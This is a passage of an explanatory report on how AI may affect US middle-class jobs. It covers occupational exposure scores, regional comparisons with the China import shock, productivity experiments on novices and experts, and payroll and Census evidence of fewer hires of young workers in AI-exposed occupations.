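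But high-paid factory workers recovered mainly by leaving manufacturing, and many could probably do so because other industries needed the same kind of work. An accountant at a furniture maker could keep the books for a hospital, since Chinese imports hurt furniture makers but didn't reduce the need for accountants elsewhere. Social Security records give people's industries but not their occupations, so this explanation is partly a guess. If it's right, AI would block such moves, because the hospital can buy the same accounting software as the furniture maker. An index of workers' own characteristics doesn't measure how many suitable jobs would be left or how many other accountants would be applying for them.

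The retraining results don't fill this gap, because they come from people with modest earnings, about $40,000 a year on average in 2010 dollars. Karen Ni, one of the study's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed workers among them were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, while the least exposed included movers and industrial truck drivers. A cashier who learns to drive a forklift may well get a raise, but a financial analyst who did the same would probably take a large pay cut. The less exposed jobs that pay as well as the analyst's, such as dentistry, take years of study.

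## Exposure scores: whose work AI could do, beside the factory workers of the 1990s

EIG's optimism about office workers and the index of their adaptability both depend on exposure scores, and small choices in how researchers build those scores can greatly change the results.

### Scoring one occupation

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the exposure ratings that many later studies use. They rated tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 19,000 tasks across roughly 1,000 occupations. They called a task directly exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could by itself at least halve the time an average worker takes without lowering quality. They called it exposed with added software if the model could do this only after someone built a program around it. They rated all other tasks as not exposed.

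The scoring rules list translating text between languages as directly exposed, so translating a short contract clearly counts. The rules assume a model that can handle only about 2,000 words at once, so translating a long report would probably require added software. Interpreting at a hospital bedside would probably not count as exposed, because the rules exclude tasks that need a lot of human contact.

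The published scores for interpreters and translators fit a list of 17 tasks, of which 13 are directly exposed, two are exposed with added software and two are not exposed. Counting only the directly exposed tasks gives a score of 13/17, or 76.5 percent. Eloundou and colleagues prefer to give each added-software task half a point, because somebody has to pay for the software. That raises the score to 14/17, or 82.4 percent.

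| How tasks that need added software count | Interpreters and translators | Average occupation | Workers with at least half of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 76.5% | 14% | 3% |
| As half a task | 82.4% | 30% | 19% |
| In full | 88.2% | 46% | 49% |

So anyone quoting these ratings can say that AI affects most of the work of either 3 percent or 49 percent of Americans, depending on how they treat software that mostly didn't exist in 2023.

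The human raters knew language models well but not the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also had the company's GPT-4 model rate the tasks. It agreed with the human raters on 81 percent of tasks about direct exposure. Both marked only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent if they had assigned those labels at random. The figures imply that GPT-4 also gave that label to only about a third of the tasks that people had called directly exposed. Agreement was much higher when exposure through added software also counted, and higher still for whole occupations, so an occupation's score is more reliable than the label on any one task.

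Even the averages are sometimes odd. Barbers, for example, score fairly high on exposure, presumably because their paperwork counts for nearly as much as cutting hair.

Occupations that score high for exposure to robots or for routine manual work tend to score low for exposure to AI, so the ranking almost reverses the one for factory automation. About 35 percent of workers in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree have more than half of their tasks exposed to AI, compared with none in jobs that need little or no preparation.

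### Counting what people use AI for

A second kind of score is based on records of how people use AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, counted a task only if it was rated feasible in the 2023 ratings and appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. They gave full weight to use in which people handed Claude the whole task and half weight to use in which people worked alongside it. They then averaged the results across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

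Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and data entry clerks scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Across computing and mathematical jobs, Claude covered 33 percent of the work, while 94 percent was feasible for AI according to the 2023 ratings. Some of that gap comes from rules and habits that better AI won't remove by itself. For instance, the 2023 ratings list authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

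This method has its own bias, because Anthropic's data leave out work done with other companies' models, such as an insurer's claims processing, and programmers use Claude unusually heavily. Anthropic puts the feasible share of office and administrative work at 90 percent, while Manning and Aguirre, who built the adaptability index, get 52.5 percent for administrative support from the same ratings. The two calculations weight tasks differently, which probably explains much of the difference.

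### How 47 percent became 9 percent

The best-known exposure estimate, from *The Future of Employment* (2013), predates ChatGPT. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. They then fitted a statistical model to nine traits of those occupations, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity the work needs, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks scored 98 percent.

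Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn answered in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to a survey in which individual workers described what they did. People with the same job title did quite different work. Only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks, for example, said they worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Judged by their own tasks, 9 percent of American workers were at high risk.

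Both figures therefore rest on the same expert opinions, and the fivefold gap comes from whether a researcher scores the job title or the individual worker. Task-level scoring is closer to how firms automate, but it depends on a fixed idea of what is hard for machines. Arntz and her co-authors assumed that dealing with people was safe from automation, which is less plausible now that software answers customers' calls.

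### Scores go out of date

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test than whether AI saves time. It tests whether AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of computer work on their own, can complete whole freelance projects. The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

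The best agent reached 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a record of 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for the company's newest model.

Unlike much office work, freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, and 240 projects is a small sample. If 41.3 percent of the work is acceptable, a client also needs someone who can spot the rest. Still, the rate rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, so any score based on what AI could do will soon be out of date.

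The 2023 ratings assumed a model that took in only text, had no recent facts and could manage only short documents. Current models read long files, search the web and operate other programs. Much of the "added software" now exists, so the bottom row of the table above is probably closest to the present. Most of the comparisons below still use the 2023 ratings because nobody has replaced them as a standard.

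### The factory workers of the 1990s and the office workers of today

EIG used these ratings to compare today's exposed workers with those who faced Chinese imports. Between 1991 and 2007, 82 percent of workers, including everyone outside manufacturing, saw no rise in Chinese imports relative to their industry's output. Another 14 percent saw a rise of less than 15 percentage points, and the remaining 5 percent, about six million people, saw a rise of 15 points or more. The rise was 15 points in tyres, 54 in computers and 77 in footwear.

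AI exposure has no such natural dividing line, so EIG tried several cutoffs for counting a worker as highly exposed. AI could do at least 90 percent of the job's tasks for under 1 percent of workers, and at least half the tasks for about 27 percent.

However broadly EIG defines exposure to AI, the exposed workers tend to have more schooling and rank higher on the pay scale than the workers who were exposed to Chinese imports. Most of the import group had no schooling beyond high school, and 6 percent had an advanced degree. In the broadest AI group, most people have at least a bachelor's degree, 18 percent have an advanced degree and 17 percent have a high-school education or less. In the narrowest AI group, three times as many people have an advanced degree as have a high-school education or less. The import group was spread fairly evenly over the pay scale, but 43 percent of the broadest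 AI group and nearly two-thirds of the narrowest are in the top third of earners.

Americans have become better educated since the 1990s, which could produce such a gap by itself, so EIG compared each group with the workforce of its own time. The import group was 10.4 percentage points more likely than other workers of the early 1990s to have no education beyond high school, while the AI groups are 14 to 24 points less likely than workers of the early 2020s.

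EIG found that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next forty had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. EIG expects this more even spread to make adjustment easier, partly because the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates when spending is too low nationwide but can't cut them for a single factory town.

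The contrast in education and pay looks solid. The contrast between places is also real, but EIG's measure of exposure exaggerates it. Most zones had very little exposure to Chinese imports, so the average was low and a footwear town's exposure could be many times the average. Average AI exposure is high because every zone has offices. If AI could do 30 percent of the work in the average zone, even a zone where AI could do all the work would have only 3.3 times the average exposure.

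A shock can be evenly spread and still be large. If AI eliminated 5 percent of jobs in the average zone and losses followed exposure, the ten most exposed zones would lose 6 percent, and the others would lose almost as much. Lower interest rates would help if jobs were disappearing because customers were spending too little, but much less if employers no longer needed the work.

EIG's other reassuring claim, that educated workers recover better from losing a job, has mixed support. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* cites one study in which displaced graduates lost 20 percent of their pay and high-school dropouts only 3 percent, and another in which more educated workers lost less. Graduates may find work sooner but take a larger pay cut, because more of their old pay came from knowing one employer's business.

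### The "wired belt"

Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, takes a much gloomier view of the same geography. Its *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) projects that AI will put 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with a range from 2.7 to 19.5 million. The projected losses are heaviest in well-paid cities such as San Jose, Seattle and Boston and in university towns such as Ann Arbor. In *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, who leads the centre, says that 14 "knowledge-driven metros" face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas and more than five times the income loss.

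Digital Planet arrives at these figures in several steps, which its methodology paper sets out:

1. From records of conversations with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, it estimates how much people already use AI to automate each kind of work activity, relative to how common that activity is in the economy.
2. It assumes that the most heavily automated activity is already 25 percent automated, and scales the others to match.
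3. It moves every activity forward by the same distance along an S-shaped growth curve. An activity that is 1 percent automated today ends up at 60 percent, and one at 10 percent ends up at 94.
4. It converts lost tasks into lost jobs with the relationship that Autor and Thompson found in several decades of American data, and reduces the loss for physical jobs.

EIG's score measures only what AI could do. It includes no growth curve or job losses, and it is similar for most kinds of desk work. Digital Planet starts from actual use, which is much higher among programmers and writers, so places with many programmers rank highest. Its growth curve then turns small differences into large ones. Under its formula, an activity that is 0.1 percent automated today would reach only 13 percent, while one that is 1 percent automated would reach 60 percent. Records of chatbot use in 2025 are a weak basis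 for such fine distinctions.

The dates are weaker still because, according to the methodology, there is no fixed conversion between distance along the curve and calendar years, so the headline's "two to five years" doesn't come out of the calculation. Autor and Thompson's relationship describes changes over decades, when workers and firms had time to adjust. Digital Planet also leaves out any jobs that AI might create, because it found too little evidence to estimate them. In a newspaper account, Angelo pairs the 9.3 million jobs with $200 billion of lost income, but that sum belongs to the slowest scenario, and the middle estimate is $757 billion a year.

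The two studies' findings on concentration are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* puts the share of jobs at risk at 9.9 percent in San Jose, the highest of any metropolitan area, and 11.3 percent in the District of Columbia. Both are less than twice the national figure of about 6 percent, whereas the ratio for the import shock was 5.8. Chakravorti's larger ratio compares the top of the ranking with manufacturing areas near the bottom, while EIG compares the top with the middle.

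The main disagreement is over how large the job losses would be. If San Jose lost a tenth of its jobs in five years, it would be in worse trouble than most towns whose industries competed with China, whatever happened elsewhere.

Manufacturing does fairly well in Digital Planet's projection, with 4.3 percent of jobs at risk. The jobs it would lose pay about 40 percent more than the industry's average, because most are in its offices, not on the shop floor.

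### Who could cope

Manning and Aguirre's adaptability index, from *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, gives equal weight to four things: savings that workers can spend quickly, how well their skills suit other jobs, how many jobs there are where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers an occupation's score. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a score of 75 means that the typical worker in that occupation is better placed than 75 percent of American workers.

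Workers in more exposed jobs tend to be more adaptable, with a correlation of 0.5, mainly because they have more savings. The January 2026 version of the paper finds 6.1 million highly exposed workers in the bottom quarter for adaptability, while the other version finds 3.3 million badly placed workers. The exact count therefore isn't very reliable, but the kinds of job in this group are clearer.

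| Occupation | Exposure score | Adaptability (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
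| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

An office clerk and a financial analyst have the same exposure to AI but almost opposite prospects. EIG's averages for education and pay combine both kinds of worker.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for the Brookings Institution by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that women make up 86 percent of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. In Anthropic's usage scores, the share of women is 16 percentage points higher in the most exposed quarter of workers than among those with no exposure. That quarter also earns 47 percent more on average, though professionals' pay raises the average and again obscures the lower pay of clerks. Import competition, by contrast, hurt men's earnings more than women's.

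The vulnerable clerks mostly don't live in the "wired belt" either. They make up 2.9 percent of workers in San Jose and 3.4 percent in San Francisco, below the average of 3.9 percent. The highest shares, up to 6.9 percent, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and governments employ many administrators. If a state government automated its paperwork, a town like Frankfort would have few other large employers to hire the clerks who lost their jobs. The effect would be more like that of the factory closures than anything likely to happen in San Jose.

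### Why a high score doesn't mean a lost job

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure to include both AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. A translator who works twice as fast may lose half the work, or may gain twice as many clients because translation is cheaper, but the exposure score is 82.4 percent either way.

As in the task model, the switch also has to save employers money. Thompson (2026) points out in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that a good demonstration doesn't show that it will. Automating a task that takes a clerk ten minutes a month may never save enough to cover the cost of connecting software to the firm's records, but the task's exposure score will still be 1.

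Exposure predicts who uses AI. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of 0.67 between the 2023 ratings and AI adoption across occupations. Exposure has been much worse at predicting employment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no relationship between those ratings and the government's projections of job growth to 2034. Their usage-based score did slightly better, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of coverage. Comparing the scores with projections is a weak test, since both are guesses about the future.

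Past exposure scores give better evidence because we can compare them with what happened. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to measure which jobs firms could move abroad. It found about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable, but ten years later most of those jobs were still growing healthily. Even for the China shock, where the imports did arrive, EIG counts six million highly exposed workers and one to two million lost jobs, and some of those losses were in other industries.

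A low score doesn't guarantee that workers will be unaffected, either. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which AI can hardly do. If many displaced clerks looked for work there, existing child care workers would face more competition even though their own exposure had not changed. Economists therefore use the scores mainly to sort occupations, then check employment records for differences between the more and less exposed, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes.

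## Experiments: does AI help novices or experts more?

Experiments measure how much AI changes people's work, which exposure scores don't. Researchers give some workers an AI tool, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' output. Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled the early studies in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and estimated an average productivity gain of 17 percent.

For the middle class, it matters more which workers AI helps. Computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of educated people who decide what to do with it, such as doctors and managers. AI would continue that trend if it mainly helps experts. If it mainly helps weaker workers catch up, it could let more people into well-paid work, or it could make that work badly paid because so many people can do it.

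### The first trials

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a trial in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. They paid each participant to write two short pieces, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first piece, they told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the writing without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on the second piece, compared with 27 for the others, and its work was about 18 percent better.

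Among people without ChatGPT, those who wrote well the first time tended to write well again, and the correlation between their first and second grades was 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. Weak writers gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while strong writers kept their grades and worked faster.

But weak writers hadn't learned to write like strong ones. A third of the ChatGPT group said they handed in its first answer unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT text that Noy and Zhang mixed in with the entries. The gap narrowed because nearly everyone submitted ChatGPT's writing. An employer might wonder how many of the writers it still needed.

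*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs. A large software firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, giving it to some agents before others, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. The least experienced resolved at least 30 percent more, while the most experienced got slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. New agents with the assistant performed as well after three months as those without it did after ten. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because those who followed its suggestions most often improved faster even when it was unavailable.

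Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 management consultants. On tasks the AI could do well, consultants who used it finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent higher. Quality rose by 43 percent among consultants in the bottom half for ability and 17 percent in the top half. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. According to MIT Sloan, even highly skilled workers couldn't easily tell which tasks the AI could do well.

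### Has the pattern held?

AI has narrowed the performance gap between novices and experts on short tasks with clear instructions. Participants in earlier trials mostly had similar schooling, so Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentine adults with a wider range of education. Each participant answered an email from an imaginary boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Without AI, those who had completed more than half of a college course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the rest. With AI, the difference was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller.

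Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated people who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had not relied on the AI for all of their thinking. But they still scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the more educated AI users.

Studies of longer or less tidy work are more divided. A review by Imas, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, includes these three:

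| Who used AI | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 5,000 software developers at three companies | 26% more completed code changes | Less experienced developers |
| Developers at Google | 21% less time per task | More experienced developers |
| 640 small-business owners in Kenya | No clear change in revenue or profit | Strong businesses gained about 15%; weak ones lost 8–10% |

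The Kenyan owners got business advice from the AI, but they still had to decide which of it to follow and run their shops themselves. This depends more on the owner's own skill than a writing task does, because a weak writer can hand in the press release ChatGPT wrote.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers before human agents took over. Skilled agents kept up their speed or improved it, but weaker agents slowed down because the easy calls had gone. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that when people used AI to teach themselves a technical subject, neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. Their gains depended on how well they could question the AI and check its answers, and those who did this badly gained little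 or did worse.

The best-known case of AI slowing experts down is probably out of date. In early 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR began a second trial that August with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the new figures probably understate the gain, because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

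AI agents have had mixed results too. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), IT administrators were more accurate and 43 percent faster with an agent built only to set the rules on who can log in to a company's systems. But *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that an agent did not help robotics developers finish more tasks, finish them sooner or write code that worked better. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major reason, so the result may not last.

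The largest of these trials, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), took place at the online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. In it, 302 of 647 customer-service workers supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, less than a tenth of all chats. Chats got shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat the agent took on. Workers could rescue a chat when the agent got stuck on a technical problem, but did worse when the customer was already angry. Workers also gave more attention to their other chats, so overall quality barely changed. Alibaba gave the agent to all its service workers the day after the trial ended.

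Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, offer a theory that could explain why the findings differ. In their model, a worker does several tasks and hands a task to AI if the AI does it better. In many cases, the gap between workers narrows as AI improves and then widens again.

Suppose one analyst scores 8 at drafting reports and 4 at advising clients, and another scores 4 and 6, for totals of 12 and 10. AI that drafts at 6 helps only the second analyst, and both now total 12. AI that drafts at 10 helps both, raising their totals to 14 and 16. The gap is as wide as it was at first, but the second analyst is now ahead, because the two draft equally well with AI and the second is better at advising. The early trials mostly tested single tasks with AI that was better than novices and no better than experts, so the narrowing they found between the two groups doesn't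 tell us much about whole jobs or stronger AI.

### Autor's case for rebuilding middle-paid work

Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, makes the most hopeful argument from the early trials, beginning with the arrival of factories. Before mass production, a skilled craftsman filed every part of a musket to fit. Factories split such work into simple steps that untrained people, including many children, could do for very low pay. Working people's living standards took about five decades to start rising. Later, more complex machines needed trained operators, and growing firms needed typists and bookkeepers. Many of these jobs paid mid-range wages, but computers later eliminated a large share of them.

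Autor thinks AI could reverse what computers did by helping people with less training make decisions that only doctors, lawyers or other highly educated experts now make. His main example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, and their median pay reached $125,900.

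The rise of nurse practitioners shows that experts' work can move to other people, but it is a weak model for the middle class because nurse practitioners have more schooling than most Americans and earn far more. AI also had nothing to do with their rise. Better electronic records helped, but Autor mostly credits new training programs and a long fight with the doctors' lobby to change the law. A paralegal with excellent AI would still need a similar change before taking over much of a lawyer's work.

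There is some evidence that AI helps people work outside their own field. Imas describes a trial with 776 Procter & Gamble employees in which AI reduced the difference between the product ideas of technical and commercial staff. Autor adds that people need a foundation to build on. For example, an electrician can learn from an online video about fuse boxes, but an amateur following the same video may get an electric shock.

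In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same AI agent and 30 minutes for a task that a software company had used to hire data scientists. The task was to predict which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the AI built this measure from the same information it then used to make predictions, so its accuracy of around 90 percent didn't show that it could predict who would leave.

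Fifteen people produced a working model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. People who delegated more to the AI finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the AI's output, and they finished less. The study was small and had no control group, so it mainly suggests what to look for. If a better AI stopped making this mistake, novices would do well, but the experts' checking would be worth less.

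### Fewer people, or cheaper skill

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger objects that the trials compare people doing the same task, whereas junior and senior staff usually do different ones. A first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner deals with clients. Even if AI improves juniors' memos more than partners', that doesn't help the juniors if partners can now get memos from AI. The trials also give AI to people who keep their jobs, so they can't measure whether firms leave posts empty, as some may already be doing with entry-level posts.

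One medical trial comes close to measuring replacement. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a trial with about 106,000 women, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings.

The customer-support result could also mean fewer jobs. Suppose a call centre has ten novices who each resolve 2 issues an hour and ten experienced agents who each resolve 3. If AI raises the novices' rate by 30 percent and doesn't change the experienced agents' rate, the centre can handle the same calls with 18 people instead of 20. An experienced agent used to resolve 50 percent more than a novice and now resolves only 15 percent more, so the centre has less reason to pay for experience. Cheaper support is unlikely to bring in many more calls, because people call when something goes wrong.

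Alibaba paid its workers the same for a standard chat whether they or the AI agent resolved it. An employer has little reason to keep doing that once it knows how much work the agent has taken over.

In Autor and Thompson's expertise model, an occupation grows and its pay falls when machines take over the hard part of the job. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this happened to taxi drivers when satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets. According to MIT lecture slides (2026), the number of taxi drivers grew by 209 percent between 2000 and 2018. Some of that growth must be due to ride-hailing apps, which also made it easier to find passengers. But satellite navigation opened the job to people who could never have memorised a city's streets, and it removed most of the value of that knowledge for drivers who had spent years acquiring it.

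If AI does the easy part of the job, as the telemarketing chatbot did, the model predicts the reverse. Noy and Zhang ask whether ChatGPT will work best with one senior advertising manager directing it or with ten juniors editing its drafts. Relying on the senior manager would leave fewer, better-paid jobs, while relying on the juniors would leave more jobs at lower pay.

Autor's hope therefore depends on AI doing enough of the difficult work to let new people in, while leaving work that still takes real training, so that pay settles somewhere in the middle. It also depends on customers wanting much more of the service when it gets cheaper. Health care may meet both conditions, since many people go without care because of its price. Customer support probably meets neither. Autor accepts that employment will fall where demand is limited and calls his argument a claim about what is possible,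 "not a forecast". He also expected AI mainly to advise the people who make decisions, but at Alibaba the AI agent handled the customer and the worker stepped in when it failed.

### What the trials leave out

Most of the tasks were short and needed no knowledge of a particular employer. When Noy and Zhang contacted their participants two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it didn't know enough about their company or customers. This problem has probably eased as AI tools have gained access to firms' own files.

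The trials also keep the same staff throughout. Alibaba's lasted 17 days, far too short for a firm to reorganise. None of these workplace trials measured total employment in an occupation or whether customers paid less and bought more. A 15 percent rise in output per hour could therefore mean 15 percent more service or 13 percent fewer hours of work.

Researchers decide who gets AI in a trial, but elsewhere workers and their employers choose. Imas cites a survey in which managers used AI at almost twice the rate of front-line staff. A tool that narrows the gap between workers when they all have it could widen that gap if better-paid workers use it more.

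Output during a trial is also a poor guide to what people will be able to do later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming tool, some with AI and some without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, but scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. People who had asked the AI to explain things did well, while those who had let it do all the work did badly. If beginners mostly let AI do the work, firms could get more output from them now but have fewer experts in ten years.

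## Payroll and tax records: young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records list everyone a firm pays each month, so unlike the experiments, they can show whether employers are hiring fewer people. In the United States, they show little change in total employment in AI-exposed jobs, but a widening gap between exposed and less exposed jobs among workers in their early twenties.

### What the payroll records show

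ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the full-time staff of a fixed set of these firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into fifths.

| Group | Change in jobs, November 2022 to June 2026 |
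|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of young people in exposed jobs fell 11 percent, while the number in other jobs rose 10 percent. Young people therefore held 19 percent fewer exposed jobs than if those jobs had grown as fast as the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The 19 percent includes growth that didn't happen as well as the actual fall, so it is too high if exposed jobs would have stopped growing anyway.

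Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, reports that workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the sample in late 2022, so even a large fall among them hardly affects the total. Among exposed occupations, the Lab gives software developers and customer service representatives as examples where the number of young workers fell. The number of young home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, rose.

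The gap comes from fewer hires. Since 2022 both hiring and departures have slowed for workers of all ages. Young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Layoffs would have made them more likely to leave. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the later count covers almost entirely different people. The 19 percent therefore consists mostly of people who never got an exposed job, rather than workers who lost one.

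Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude in each occupation. In occupations where people handed whole tasks to Claude one standard deviation more often, young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40. Working alongside Claude had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster job growth for people over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, although Claude's users are not typical of all workers.

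Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and courses more easily than judgement they learn on the job. New graduates have mostly book knowledge. Experience seems to protect clerks less than professionals, though. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment in the most exposed jobs also fell behind employment in less exposed jobs for workers up to age 30.

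Base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires was not obviously related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also tend to avoid cutting pay, so pay may adjust later.

The headline figure has changed with each version of the study. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16 percent, both from regressions that compared workers within the same firm. The 19 percent comes from the simpler division above, which gives 15 percent for July 2025, so the gap widened by four points in eleven months, not the six points between 13 and 19. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they now depend more on how the researchers prepare the data. This weakens the evidence, because comparing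 workers within a firm was the best check on whether young people simply worked for firms that were doing badly.

### What government records show

American employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter, and the Census Bureau turns these reports into records that link workers to employers (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). These records cover far more employers than ADP's sample. Tucker (*You're (not) Hired*, 2026) used them to study workers aged 22 to 24. The records give a worker's industry but not their occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a programmer at a supermarket chain may not.

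In the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state, employment of these young workers fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from fewer hires, including fewer replacements for people who had left. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by staff, had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate means fewer hires when the workforce is smaller. An employer that used to hire 30 young people a year for a young workforce of 100 would match that rate with about 26 hires if that workforce shrank to 88.

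In *Graduating Into Disruption*, a second Census Bureau paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) studied new college graduates. They scored each major by how exposed its earlier graduates' jobs were, so a subject that mostly produces programmers scores high. They then linked graduation records to later earnings in any job and compared successive classes across majors. In the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of having a job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent.

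About half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates, according to Gioino's *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (2026). The other half came from moves into worse-paid industries, such as restaurants and shops. A loss of 13 percent is about what economists expect for people who graduate into a severe recession. The loss shrinks as graduates change jobs, but it hadn't disappeared by the end of the period studied.

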